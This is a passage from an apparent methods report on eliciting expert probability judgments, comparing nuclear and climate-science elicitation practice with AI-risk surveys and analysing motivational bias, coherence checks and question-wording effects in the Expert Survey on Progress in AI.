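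Organizers could therefore use seed questions to look for motives in AI forecasts. If an expert overestimates nearly everything, with true values falling into the four ranges 1, 8, 1 and 0 times, their statistical accuracy drops to about 0.06. A score this low could have many causes. To test for a motive, the organizers could include some seed questions on which the expert has a stake and some on which they don't. If the expert overestimates only where they want a high answer, that would be evidence of a motive. The organizers would have to choose the questions carefully, because an expert who wants AI to look safe may have no stake in how fast chip production grows.

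### Protection against motivational bias

Elicitation practitioners call any distortion of an answer caused by what the expert stands to gain or wants to happen motivational bias. The term covers both motivated reasoning and deliberate misstatement. Carl Spetzler and Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein described the problem in *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (1975). A sales manager, for example, may forecast low sales to look good when actual sales are higher. Spetzler and Staël von Holstein advised interviewers to look for such motives before asking for any numbers, and to explain that a probability describes what the expert knows and is not a promise.

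*Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Gilberto Montibeller and Detlof von Winterfeldt, 2015) describes motivational biases as hard to correct. Its suggestions include recruiting experts with different points of view, using scoring rules that reward honest answers, asking the expert to consider a bet against the outcome they want, and breaking the question into parts. Breaking the question up makes it harder for an expert to reach a desired total without noticing, but an expert who can see how the parts combine can still aim for that total, as the 12.8% example shows.

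Incentives seem to work where outcomes arrive quickly, but nobody can offer similar rewards for forecasts about 2100. Stillwell and colleagues report that weather forecasters' probabilities of rain were off by only about 3 to 4 percentage points on average, and that the forecasters' Brier scores counted toward promotion. The forecasters also got constant practice, so the incentive alone doesn't explain their accuracy. They did only about as well as other experts when forecasting things they didn't routinely assign probabilities to.

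A motive can also lead people to overestimate a risk. Stillwell and colleagues describe a "value-induced bias", common in medicine, in which people routinely overestimate the chance of a terrible outcome such as a brain tumor. A doctor has good reason to order a test when the chance of cancer is 2%, but should not report that chance as 10%. AI safety researchers could make the same mistake, and excluding only people with financial interests from a panel would not prevent it.

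These protections change the conditions under which experts answer, but they don't measure how much bias remains. A disclosure form can show that a panelist owns shares in an AI company, but the organizers still have to decide whether to exclude that person, balance them with a critic or just publish the fact. For AI, balance is probably the only practical choice, since excluding everyone with a career, investment or public position at stake would remove most of the people who know the subject.

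### What AI forecasters can borrow

Rae and Alexander object that safety researchers take elicited numbers too literally, for instance by running expert opinions through elaborate algorithms and then announcing that certain companies are safer than others. For the rarest failures, experts never find out whether their estimates were right, so experience doesn't make them better at estimating. Rae and Alexander think a probability given under these conditions is, in practice, an endorsement of the design and of the process that produced it. Harper and colleagues describe NUREG-1150 as an attempt to show the range of plausible risk rather than to find a best estimate, and they warn that the true risk could lie outside that range.

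Rae and Alexander still think experts deserve special trust when they understand the specific causes at work. An engineer can estimate when a hot pipe will burst because laboratories have measured how metal weakens with heat. Rae and Alexander contrast predicting how a given amount of carbon dioxide will affect temperature with predicting how governments will respond. Many questions about AI control are more like the one about governments, because they depend on what companies build, what regulators allow and how systems that don't exist yet will behave.

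Researchers have started to use structured elicitation for narrower AI risks. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Malcolm Murray and colleagues ran a pilot study in which experts used results from Cybench, a test of hacking skills, to estimate probabilities in a risk scenario. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by Steve Barrett and colleagues, breaks nine kinds of cyberattack into steps and combines estimates from human experts and AI-simulated experts. Like NUREG-1150, it uses random sampling to carry the uncertainty in each estimate through to the final result.

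These methods suit forecasts of cyberattacks better than forecasts of a permanent loss of control, because cyberattacks already happen and some of their steps can be tested. For long-run risks, AI forecasters can still use private interviews, written reasoning and the separation of proponents from evaluators, but they lack the laboratory data that nuclear experts had for at least some of their estimates. The methods also take a lot of labor. NUREG-1150 needed months of work from about 40 people, while the Expert Survey on Progress in AI reached thousands of researchers with a questionnaire. The organizers of a survey that size can't interview everyone, but they could ask a random subset of respondents to explain any answers that conflict.

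## How climate scientists' judgments are elicited and compared

Climate scientists also forecast events that nobody has observed, over horizons of a century or more. Many of their forecasts form a chain in which greenhouse gases warm the planet, the warming may set off an abrupt change such as the loss of an ice sheet, and that change may do great damage. AI forecasters similarly estimate when advanced AI will arrive, whether people will lose control of it, and how much harm would follow.

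Climate change and AI risk are both publicly controversial, and each side suspects the other's motives. A climate scientist might exaggerate a danger to attract research money, or play it down to please an industry. Scientists may also underestimate a risk without wanting it to be small, because their colleagues demand stronger evidence for alarming claims than for reassuring ones.

### Sixteen scientists and one outlier

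For *Subjective Judgments by Climate Experts* (1995), M. Granger Morgan and David Keith interviewed 16 leading US climate scientists face to face. They asked for probability distributions for several quantities, including climate sensitivity, the amount the planet eventually warms if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. Fifteen expected roughly 2 to 4 °C, and one expected well under 1 °C.

The experts disagreed much more about how the temperature difference between the poles and the equator would change than about climate sensitivity. *Methods for Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft chapter of guidance for the US Climate Change Science Program, describes the two as closely related but notes that scientists had discussed sensitivity far more widely. Some of the agreement about sensitivity may therefore have come from familiarity with the published figures. An AI survey could look for the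 same effect by asking for both a much-quoted forecast, such as the year AGI arrives, and a related one that is rarely quoted.

Like Stillwell and colleagues in nuclear safety, CCSP recommends asking redundant questions to test consistency. Morgan and Keith also asked the scientists what they might believe after further research, which allows a check on coherence over time. A coherent expert can't expect research to increase the variance of their distribution on average, although an unexpected result can leave them less certain than before.

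### Asking about each level of warming

For *Expert judgements on the response of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2007), Zickfeld, Levermann and colleagues interviewed 12 climate scientists about the system of Atlantic currents that carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south. They spent two years developing the 60-page interview, which usually took five to seven hours.

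The scientists first gave the smallest and largest global warming they thought possible between 2000 and 2100. For different levels of warming within that range, they then estimated the chance that the circulation would collapse or become certain to collapse by 2100. Of the eleven who answered, four gave a chance of at least 5% at 2 °C of warming, three gave at least 40% at 4 °C, and four gave at least 50% at 6 °C. Three considered a collapse this century impossible.

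Asking about each level of warming separately keeps disagreements about the ocean apart from disagreements about future emissions. An analyst can then calculate the overall risk with the law of total probability. Suppose an expert gives a 50% chance of 2 °C, 40% of 4 °C and 10% of 6 °C, and puts the chance of collapse at zero, 10% and 50% respectively. The overall risk is 0 + 4% + 5% = 9%. More than half of that comes from 6 °C of warming, which the expert thinks unlikely. Asking only about 2 °C, the most likely level, would give an estimate of zero.

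The scientists took collapse more seriously than climate model results would suggest. None of 11 models in an earlier comparison produced a collapse within 140 years, even when carbon dioxide quadrupled. But the scientists had rated the models poorly earlier in the interview, giving their treatment of meltwater from glaciers an average of 1.4 out of 5. These ratings offer a reason other than alarmism for the scientists' disagreement with the models. They are more convincing than an excuse given after a challenge because they came first, though the scientists had received the questions about two weeks in advance.

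### What Zickfeld's team did with inconsistent answers

Zickfeld and colleagues asked scientists about the same 4 °C of warming in two ways. The scientists first gave a probability distribution for the strength of the circulation in 2100, and in another question estimated the chance that a collapse would have happened or become irreversible by then. Nine scientists gave reasonably consistent answers. For two others, the distribution implied a rather low probability of collapse compared with their direct estimate.

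Their answers were technically coherent. The probability that the circulation has collapsed by 2100 can't be higher than the probability that it has either collapsed or become certain to collapse by then, but it can be much lower if the ocean responds slowly. When the team contacted the two scientists, one could not readily reconstruct the reasoning and did not ask for a change. The other had the chance to review the paper and sent no corrections. The team might have learned more by asking them during the interviews, as analysts in the nuclear studies could.

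AI surveys could easily run into the same ambiguity. An expert might give a 5% chance that people will have lost control of AI by 2050, and a 20% chance that by then they will either have lost it or be unable to avoid losing it. These answers are consistent, but a respondent who reads "lost control" in the second sense will seem to contradict one who reads it in the first.

Another check used two scenarios that were identical for 70 years. In both, carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year until it had doubled, which takes about 70 years. Carbon dioxide then stayed level in one scenario and kept rising until it had quadrupled in the other. The scientists drew the circulation's response to each scenario, and they didn't look back at their first curve when drawing the second. The curves should have matched for the first 70 years, but some scientists drew a somewhat stronger response in the quadrupling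 scenario.

Zickfeld and colleagues treated the differences as an indication of the error to expect in the drawings. But the differences they describe all go in the same direction, which random errors should not do. The prospect of a quadrupling may have influenced how the scientists drew the earlier decades. AI researchers could run a similar test by describing two futures that are identical until 2035, after which one becomes far more dangerous, and asking each expert about 2030 in both. Any consistent difference between the 2030 forecasts would show that the later events had affected them.

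Zickfeld and three others, including Morgan and Keith, used a similar design in 2010 to ask 14 climate scientists about three future levels of heating by greenhouse gases and other causes. At the highest level, 13 of them gave at least a 50% chance that the climate would undergo a "basic state change" or become committed to one.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

In *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009) let experts give a lower and an upper probability. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a small further change, such as slightly more warming, has a disproportionately large effect. The study covered a reorganization of the Atlantic circulation, melting of the Greenland ice sheet, breakup of the West Antarctic ice sheet, dieback of the Amazon rainforest and a shift toward more persistent El Niño conditions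 in the Pacific.

Of the 52 experts who took part, 43 gave probabilities. They considered low warming (under 2 °C above the level in 2000), medium warming (2–4 °C) and high warming (over 4 °C), with each scenario running to 2200. For each tipping point, a computer questionnaire took them through these steps:

1. They said whether crossing the tipping point was more or less likely than not crossing it.
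2. They ruled out verbal descriptions of probability that didn't fit their belief.
3. They gave cautious lower and upper probabilities.
4. The questionnaire checked their answers against each other, and they could revise them after seeing the compiled results.

A third of the probability ranges covered at least half of the scale from zero to one. The experts set the lower bound at zero in 71% of cases for low warming, but in only 10% for high warming. These lower bounds matter because asking about a disaster can make it seem more likely. Someone who thought of a disaster only because the questionnaire mentioned it could express both concern and doubt with a range of zero to 20%.

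Kriegler and colleagues also compared each expert's answers across the three levels of warming. With one exception, concerning the Amazon, neither the lower nor the upper probabilities fell as the warming increased. This order is expected, but coherence doesn't require it. An expert who thought extreme warming would bring more rain to the Amazon could coherently reverse it. The questionnaire also flagged problems that the experts could then correct, so their final answers don't show how consistent they would have been without this help.

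Researchers disagree about whether probability ranges are useful. CCSP advises against asking people how uncertain they are about a probability, because the probability already expresses their uncertainty. It makes an exception for cases where two experts both answer 30%, but one has studied the question for years and the other knows very little about it. Millner, Calel and colleagues, in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty*, point out that standard elicitations assume that probabilities can capture what experts know. The exception probably covers much of AI forecasting, where Lohn also sees a need to record ignorance separately from the probability.

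### When one disaster makes another more likely

Kriegler and colleagues asked the experts how crossing one tipping point would affect the chance of later crossing another. Most respondents saw an effect in 12 of the 20 possible cases, and in seven of those the majority expected the first event to make the second more likely. The experts gave the size of an effect as the factor by which it would change their probability of the second event.

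Experts can also be incoherent when they give factors. An expert who gives an event a 40% chance can't also say that another event would triple it, because the result would be 120%. The same factor would be fine for an event with a 10% chance. The study asked for one range of factors per pair of events for all levels of warming, although the right factor depends on the starting probability.

For ordinary conditional forecasts, there is also a less obvious rule:

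P(B | A) ÷ P(B) = P(A | B) ÷ P(A)

If learning that A happens would double someone's probability for B, then learning that B happens must double their probability for A. Suppose an expert gives a 30% chance that AGI arrives by 2035 and a 10% chance that people lose control of AI by 2050, rising to 20% if AGI arrives by 2035. The expert then gives a 6% chance that both happen. That is 60% of the 10% chance that people lose control, so learning that people lose control by 2050 should raise the expert's probability for AGI by 2035 from 30% to 60%. This rule doesn't apply to the factors in the tipping-point study, because those describe the effect of an earlier event on a later one.

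Kriegler and colleagues combined the experts' answers to estimate the chance of crossing at least one of the five tipping points. Without information about how events are related, their individual probabilities give only a range for the chance that at least one happens. If two events have chances of 30% and 20%, that range is 30% to 50%, and the chance is exactly 44% if they are independent. For the five tipping points, the team calculated a minimum chance of 16% under medium warming and 56% under high warming. These minimums allow for large differences in how much weight each expert deserves. If the experts are weighted equally, the minimums are 36% and 69%.

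### The ice-sheet panel

Jonathan Bamber and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, questioned 22 experts about the ice sheets of Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica. They weighted the experts by Cooke's method, which scores people on questions with known answers. The combined forecasts for how much the ice sheets will raise the sea by 2100 were:

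| Warming by 2100 | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5 °C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

With the expansion of warmer seawater and the melting of smaller glaciers included, the 95th percentile for 5 °C exceeds two meters.

Bamber's team also asked how losses from the ice sheets were related. Dependence hardly affects the average total loss, but it can greatly increase the chance of an extreme one. If two ice sheets each have a 5% chance of a very large loss, the chance of both is 0.25% if the losses are independent and 5% if they always occur together. Accounting for dependence raised the study's estimates by about 15%.

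AI risks may depend on each other too. A race between companies could make both a loss of control over AI and a terrorist's misuse of it more likely. An expert could then give a reasonable forecast for each danger separately but far too low an estimate of the chance of both happening.

### Morgan's advice

After decades of such interviews, Morgan gave a 2014 talk, *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, that set out some rules for doing them well and warned about their misuse. Morgan accepts that experts' probabilities are subjective but insists that they obey the laws of probability. Morgan also advises interviewers to ask for numbers instead of words. When members of a scientific board at the US Environmental Protection Agency gave the lowest probability they would call "likely", their answers differed by a factor of about 10,000.

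Interviewers should ask for the extremes first and the best estimate last, because people tend to stay too close to the first number they mention. In Morgan's example, a colleague says the drive to the airport takes at most 45 minutes. Asked whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute trip and raises the maximum to 65. CCSP finds this kind of challenge quite effective against overconfidence but doubts that practice on almanac questions helps much. In the nuclear safety literature, the students whose ranges improved had seen their results over several weeks, and few expert panels have that much time.

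Morgan often brings a junior researcher who has recently reviewed the literature and can point out when an answer conflicts with published work. Sometimes the expert has forgotten the work and changes the answer. More often the expert knows the work but distrusts it, for example because they doubt how a group calibrated its instruments. This distrust could be sound judgment or motivated reasoning. The interviewer could help tell which by also asking about the instruments of a group whose results the expert likes.

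Morgan's main warning is that on some subjects even knowledgeable people cannot predict what will happen. This becomes more likely as a question depends less on established science and more on how people and societies behave. Morgan also warns against treating elicitation as a cheap substitute for research, which fits the title of a related paper, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014).

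### Whether to combine the experts

Morgan generally prefers to show each expert's answers separately, because a combined distribution may represent nobody's opinion if the experts have different theories of how the climate works. A lone dissenter may also be right, although the outlier in Morgan and Keith's study now looks wrong. Kriegler's and Bamber's teams combined their experts' answers, which is more convenient for a government that has to choose the height of a sea wall.

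Averaging experts' answers at each step in a series of forecasts can badly distort the overall risk. Suppose one AI expert gives a 90% chance of AGI by 2040 and a 2% chance of losing control if it arrives, and another gives 10% and 50%. Assuming no risk without AGI, their overall risks are 1.8% and 5%, which average 3.4%. An analyst who averages each step first gets a 50% chance of AGI and a 26% chance of losing control, which multiply to 13%, more than twice either expert's overall risk. Analysts should therefore calculate each expert's overall risk before combining the forecasts. Morgan similarly warns against putting combined distributions into a nonlinear model, where the output isn't proportional to the inputs.

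Asking experts separately can also reveal uncertainty that a consensus hides. CCSP compares 24 experts' estimates of how much airborne particles cool the planet with the range in the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. More than half of the experts allowed for values clearly below the bottom of the IPCC's range. CCSP suggests that the IPCC may have been overconfident, but the experts' ranges could also have been too wide.

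### What later evidence showed

Most of these judgments still can't be scored. A forecast of what happens at 4 °C of warming can be checked only if the planet warms that much. Many forecasts about AI also depend on conditions that may never occur.

Later IPCC assessments give some indirect evidence of how accurate the experts were. In 2021 the IPCC put climate sensitivity at about 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C, close to what most of Morgan and Keith's experts had expected about 25 years earlier. It also expected the Atlantic circulation to weaken this century, as all 12 of Zickfeld's experts had. But it had medium confidence that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100, which is more consistent with the experts who gave collapse a low probability than with those who gave it a high one. The IPCC also relies on expert judgment, so its agreement with earlier experts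 is weaker evidence than an observed outcome.

Kriegler's experts and Zickfeld's gave broadly similar answers about the Atlantic. Five scientists took part in both studies, so the similarity isn't independent confirmation.

### What climate researchers concluded about motives

Zickfeld's team attributed the inconsistencies in experts' answers to delays in the ocean and imprecise drawing, and Kriegler's team let experts correct theirs. Neither team used inconsistent answers to infer motives. As with NUREG-1150, a test for motives would need the uncorrected answers too.

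CCSP considers motivational bias a small problem, on the grounds that nearly all experts try to give their best judgment, out of professional integrity and because they may have to defend their answers to colleagues. Morgan, Dowlatabadi, Keith and colleagues published the final guidance in 2009 as *Best Practice Approaches for Characterizing, Communicating and Incorporating Scientific Uncertainty*. Some of them conduct these interviews, so they were judging their own method. Their long experience gives their view some weight, but they don't measure the bias. Expecting to defend an answer should encourage care, as it did in the experiments Kunda reviewed, but it could also push experts toward what their colleagues already believe.

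One of the 12 experts in the Atlantic study, Stefan Rahmstorf, also helped to design it and choose the participants. Zickfeld and colleagues expected no bias from this because Rahmstorf answered before seeing anyone else's results. This kept him from copying other experts, but it could not keep him from favoring a result he may have wanted.

### From warming to advanced AI

The climate design carries over to AI fairly directly:

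| Climate question | AI question |
|---|---|
| How much will the planet warm by 2100? | When will AGI arrive? |
| At each level of warming, how likely is a tipping point? | For each arrival date, how likely are people to lose control? |
| If a tipping point is crossed, how much damage follows? | If people lose control, how much harm follows? |

Suppose an expert gives a 30% chance that AGI arrives before 2035, 40% that it arrives between 2035 and 2050, and 30% that it arrives later or never. The expert puts the chance of losing control by 2060 at 20%, 10% and 2% in these cases, so the overall risk is 6% + 4% + 0.6% = 10.6%. If the expert also thinks half of such losses would lead to extinction or something as bad, the risk of that outcome is 5.3%. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked directly for a similar estimate of that final risk. Asking the same people for the other probabilities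 as well would have made it possible to compare their direct estimates with the ones their other answers imply.

Experts' views on the last link may differ by profession. CCSP cites the economist William Nordhaus's 1994 survey on damage from climate change, which found that social and natural scientists differed systematically. A similar divide among AI experts could reflect different knowledge of how societies cope with disasters rather than different wishes.

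The parallel between climate and AI forecasts is weakest in the middle of the chain of judgments. Once an expert assumes 4 °C of warming, the fate of an ice sheet depends almost entirely on physics, but control of AI still depends heavily on human choices after an expert assumes an arrival date. Morgan's warning, like Rae and Alexander's, therefore applies much more to AI control. Climate elicitations have the same difficulty at the start of their chain, because emissions depend on politics and technology. When Ho, Budescu and colleagues asked experts about emissions in 2100, the answers varied widely (*Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, 2019).

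Climate scientists also have a shared scale, temperature. They agree on what 4 °C means, and nearly all of them expect the risk of tipping to rise with temperature, so it is worth asking an expert who gives a lower risk at a higher temperature to explain why. AI risk has no comparable scale. Many experts think advanced AI would be more dangerous if it arrived earlier, but another might coherently think it would be safer because fewer companies would be able to build the systems.

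Finally, unlike glaciologists, some AI experts build the systems whose risks they estimate. A high estimate may lead them or their governments to take more care, whereas ice sheets don't react to forecasts. An AI expert could therefore give a low probability of disaster because they expect others to believe the probability is high and act to reduce it.

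## How question wording changes AI experts' answers

Zickfeld's team could tell that the form of a question affected the answers because the same climate scientists answered twice. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) allows a different check because its organizers chose at random which wording each AI researcher saw. If two wordings ask about the same event, two large random groups should give nearly the same answer. Psychologists call a difference caused by wording alone a framing effect.

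In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would outperform people at every task, and others when machines would do so in every occupation. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, while the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. Each respondent also saw at most one of three versions of a question about human extinction.

Only 15% of invited researchers took part, so the survey is a weaker guide to what AI researchers in general believe. The low response rate matters less for comparing wordings, because the organizers randomly assigned wordings to people who had already decided to take part. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, so few people could have skipped a question because they disliked its wording.

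Experts gave these answers in October 2023, and their views have changed since. In the 14 months between the previous survey and this one, the expected date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) became 13 years earlier.

### Every task or every occupation

In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast of the 1,714 people who answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) reached a 50% probability in 2047. The combined forecast of the 774 people who answered the question about full automation of labor (FAOL) reached 50% in 2116. This 69-year gap is not an accident of one sample, since the gap was 104 years in 2022 and about 75 years in 2016.

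The order of the two dates is also odd. Occupations seem to consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI) should also be able to do every occupation (FAOL). If so, FAOL by 2047 should be at least as likely as HLMI by 2047. But Adamczewski (2024) recalculated the forecasts by the published method in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found that FAOL did not reach 20% until 2051. The respondents as a group therefore gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and FAOL less than 20%. The nearest coherent answers to 50% and 20% are 35% for both, at a distance of √(0.15² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.21. By comparison, the expert who gave 50%, 30% and 60% for AGI arriving in the 2030s, the 2040s and either decade had an incoherence score of only 0.115.

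Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so experts who fear a war or a collapse could give FAOL a later date without contradicting themselves. But that fear would have to be very strong to explain the gap. Suppose the FAOL group also gave a 50% chance by 2047 if science continues, and no chance if it doesn't. Their overall estimate would fall below 20% only if they thought science had less than a 40% chance of avoiding a major disruption by then. That would be a very pessimistic view for people who were mostly optimistic about AI's long-run effects.

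The preceding questions may have mattered more. The FAOL group first forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, most often one in computing or mathematics, and estimated when that would happen. Someone who has just said that machines won't replace mathematicians until 2100 can hardly predict full automation by 2050. The HLMI group could have thought of the same obstacle, but nothing prompted them to. The organizers could test this explanation by asking half of a future FAOL group about full automation first.

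Respondents may also have understood the two questions differently. Based on their testing of the questions, Grace and colleagues think some people may associate occupations, but not tasks, with physical work. Others may have forecast when employers would replace their workers, although both definitions told them to consider feasibility, not adoption. These respondents would have forecast two different events, so they could coherently give a later date for one of them. So could anyone who thinks an occupation involves more than its component tasks.

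The 2025 journal version by Grace and colleagues includes a third estimate. Respondents said how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. At that pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. Machines can't do everything until the slowest area reaches human level, which could take far longer than the median, so this estimate may favor the earlier date less than it seems to.

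### Dates for probabilities, or probabilities for dates

The comparison between fixed years and fixed probabilities is cleaner, because both groups saw the same definition of HLMI. One group estimated how many years it would take for the chance that HLMI is feasible to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other estimated the chance that HLMI would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with a settled view has a single curve of probability rising over time, and their answers in either format should be points on it. If the curve reaches 50% after 20 years, they should answer "20 years" when asked about a 50% chance and "50%" when asked about 20 years.

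Grace and colleagues found that HLMI reached a 50% chance after 17 years in the group that gave years, and after 34 years in the group that gave probabilities. The median answers that Adamczewski reports, before any curve fitting, show the same pattern:

| Format | Median answers |
|---|---|
| Probabilities fixed, respondents give years | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 years, 90% in 50 years |
| Years fixed, respondents give probabilities | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20 years, 50% in 40 years |

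The typical respondent in one group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, while the typical respondent in the other gave it 30%. The effect also appears in narrower forecasts. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the median chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 was 50%. Among those who gave years, about 85% named a year before 2043.

The 2016 and 2022 surveys found the same effect, and nobody knows which format is more accurate. Grace and colleagues therefore give both formats equal weight. Their published date of 2047, then 24 years away, lies between the dates from the two formats, which are 17 years apart.

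One possible cause is that the fixed-probabilities format asks everyone for the year when HLMI will be 90% likely, including people who doubt it will ever be that likely. Some respondents typed "never" or "infinity," which the analysts replaced with 100 million years. Others may have felt they had to give an ordinary number, which would make the fixed-probabilities group's dates too early.

The effect doesn't appear in every survey. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025) used both formats to ask 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive and feel from its own point of view. The median dates didn't differ significantly between formats (p = 0.88). This suggests that analysts can't correct for the format by adding a fixed number of years to every forecast.

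Still, the formats may have mattered for forecasts later in the century. Among AI researchers who gave probabilities, the median chance of such a system by 2100 was 70%. Among those who gave dates, the median year for a 90% chance was 2100. The statistical test compared only the dates at which each person's forecast reached 50%, so it would have missed this difference. Dreksler and colleagues caution that people who gave dates couldn't answer "never."

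Other changes in wording have no visible effect. ESPAI asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research, and half the respondents in 2023 saw an extra example, about reducing bias in AI models. Their answers were almost the same as everyone else's.

### Three questions about extinction

The three extinction questions in the 2023 survey asked for the probability that a given cause would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

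| Cause | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Answers to the 100-year version are consistent with the rules of probability, since a catastrophe within a century can't be more likely than one at any time. Answers to the question about control are inconsistent with those rules, because failing to control AI is only one way that AI advances could lead to catastrophe. For example, a dictator might use an obedient system to build weapons that kill everyone. The probability for failed control should therefore be no higher than the probability for AI advances in general, but its median was twice as high and its mean was 3.2 percentage points higher.

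The difference between the means has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference was in the same direction in 2022, when much smaller groups gave means of 15.7% for AI advances and 20.5% for failed control.

No individual respondent contradicted themselves, because nobody answered both questions. Someone who gave 10% to failed control might have given 12% to AI advances in general. But random groups of this size should have similar beliefs. If everyone considered failed control no more likely than the broader cause, the mean and median for failed control would be no higher either, apart from chance. (The problem with medians in the earlier example of three experts and three decades can't arise here, because one event is part of the other.) So some respondents must have given failed control a higher probability than they would have given AI advances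 in general.

The data don't show how many experts gave higher answers. All of them might have answered 3.2 points higher, or 8% might have answered 40 points higher while the rest stayed coherent.

Naming a mechanism may have made catastrophe easier to imagine, as support theory predicts. Or some respondents may have assumed that humans could not control AI and estimated only the chance that extinction would follow. Such a conditional forecast could be higher without being incoherent.

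Grace and colleagues describe the answers as mostly consistent, and they are consistent enough for many purposes. A government that wants to know whether AI researchers see a serious risk learns much the same from a median of 5% as from one of 10%. But a change in wording that doubles the median is a serious problem for anyone looking for small biases.

### Why differences in motive can't explain these gaps

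Random assignment gives every group of respondents roughly the same mix of motives. Suppose a fifth of respondents own shares in AI companies, and wishful thinking lowers their estimates of extinction risk by five percentage points. Each group's mean then falls by about one point, so the difference between groups barely changes. The gaps between wordings therefore measure incoherence that differences in motive can't explain.

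Motives could still matter if one wording brings out a wish that another doesn't. AI researchers may not want to believe that machines will soon replace them, and the FAOL group had just been thinking about that possibility. The HLMI group may have the same wish, but a question about "every task" feels less personal. Analysts could test this by checking whether the gap is larger among people with more to lose. A wish less easily explains the difference between 17 and 34 years, because both groups were forecasting the same event.

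Wording can also shift answers as much as a difference in motive might. In the earlier example of a test for motives, a financial stake in AI explained at most three percentage points of the stakeholders' gap. Changing the cause of extinction in the question from AI advances to failed control moved the mean answer by 3.2 points. A researcher who asked company employees one question and professors the other could easily mistake the effect of wording for financial bias.

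Comparisons between surveys have the same weakness. Grace and colleagues note that AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gave a median of 3% for AI causing extinction by 2100, lower than ESPAI's 5% within 100 years. But ESPAI also counted permanent disempowerment, and the tournament's participants had spent months discussing the subject, so the two percentages alone can't show which group was more worried.

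### How much depends on the analyst

Analysts' choices also affect the dates that surveys report. ESPAI respondents gave only three points each, so Grace and colleagues estimated the rest of each person's curve by fitting a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable parameters. They then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 data with different methods.

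The combined forecast hardly changed when Adamczewski used curves that passed through all three points instead of gamma distributions. A gamma distribution can pass exactly through two points but usually not three, so some of the gamma fits were poor. One respondent thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the probability at 99.98%. Most fits were better than this.

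The choice between mean and median mattered more. Suppose 60 experts are certain that full automation will be feasible by 2080, and 40 are certain that it never will be. The mean probability rises to 60% by 2080 and stays there, while the median jumps from zero to 100%. The FAOL answers for 2080 and 2100 were similarly split, with one large cluster near zero and another near 100%.

Adamczewski also combined the HLMI and FAOL answers, giving each question equal weight. The table shows the year in which each forecast reaches a given probability.

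| Answers and method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, mean of fitted gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, mean of fitted gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median of exact curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 50% date for FAOL differs slightly from the published 2116. A headline could thus cite 2047, 2073 or 2110 from the same survey. The 80% date for FAOL is more than 700 years later than the 80% date for both questions combined, largely because the mean gives a lot of weight to people who think full automation will never be feasible.

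The argument for combining the questions is that readers will otherwise pick the date they prefer. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. The sample is small, and the writers may have copied the first date they saw, since the survey's abstract mentions HLMI first. Even so, many of their readers would not have learned that a similar question produced a date 69 years later.

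The combined date of 2073 also hides the conflict, since neither question produced it. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that combining the questions is an improvement, and has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean. According to a footnote, purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" when it depends so much on framing. But the published HLMI date already combines answers from two question formats, which differ by 17 years, so keeping HLMI and FAOL separate doesn't avoid the problem. A planner who needs one forecast can reasonably use a combined one, but anyone checking for coherence needs the answers to each wording separately.

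### One in 30 million

The largest known effect of this kind comes from a side study to the XPT that surveyed members of the public. In a survey of 912 college graduates, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw ten examples of probabilities, including the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and the 1-in-10-million chance that a newborn will become US president. They then filled in the missing number in "1 in X" for each risk. The median estimates were 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

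Since 2% is 1 in 50, the median estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. In both formats, the median for extinction from AI was lower than the median for extinction from any cause, so a coherence check that used only one format would have found no problem.

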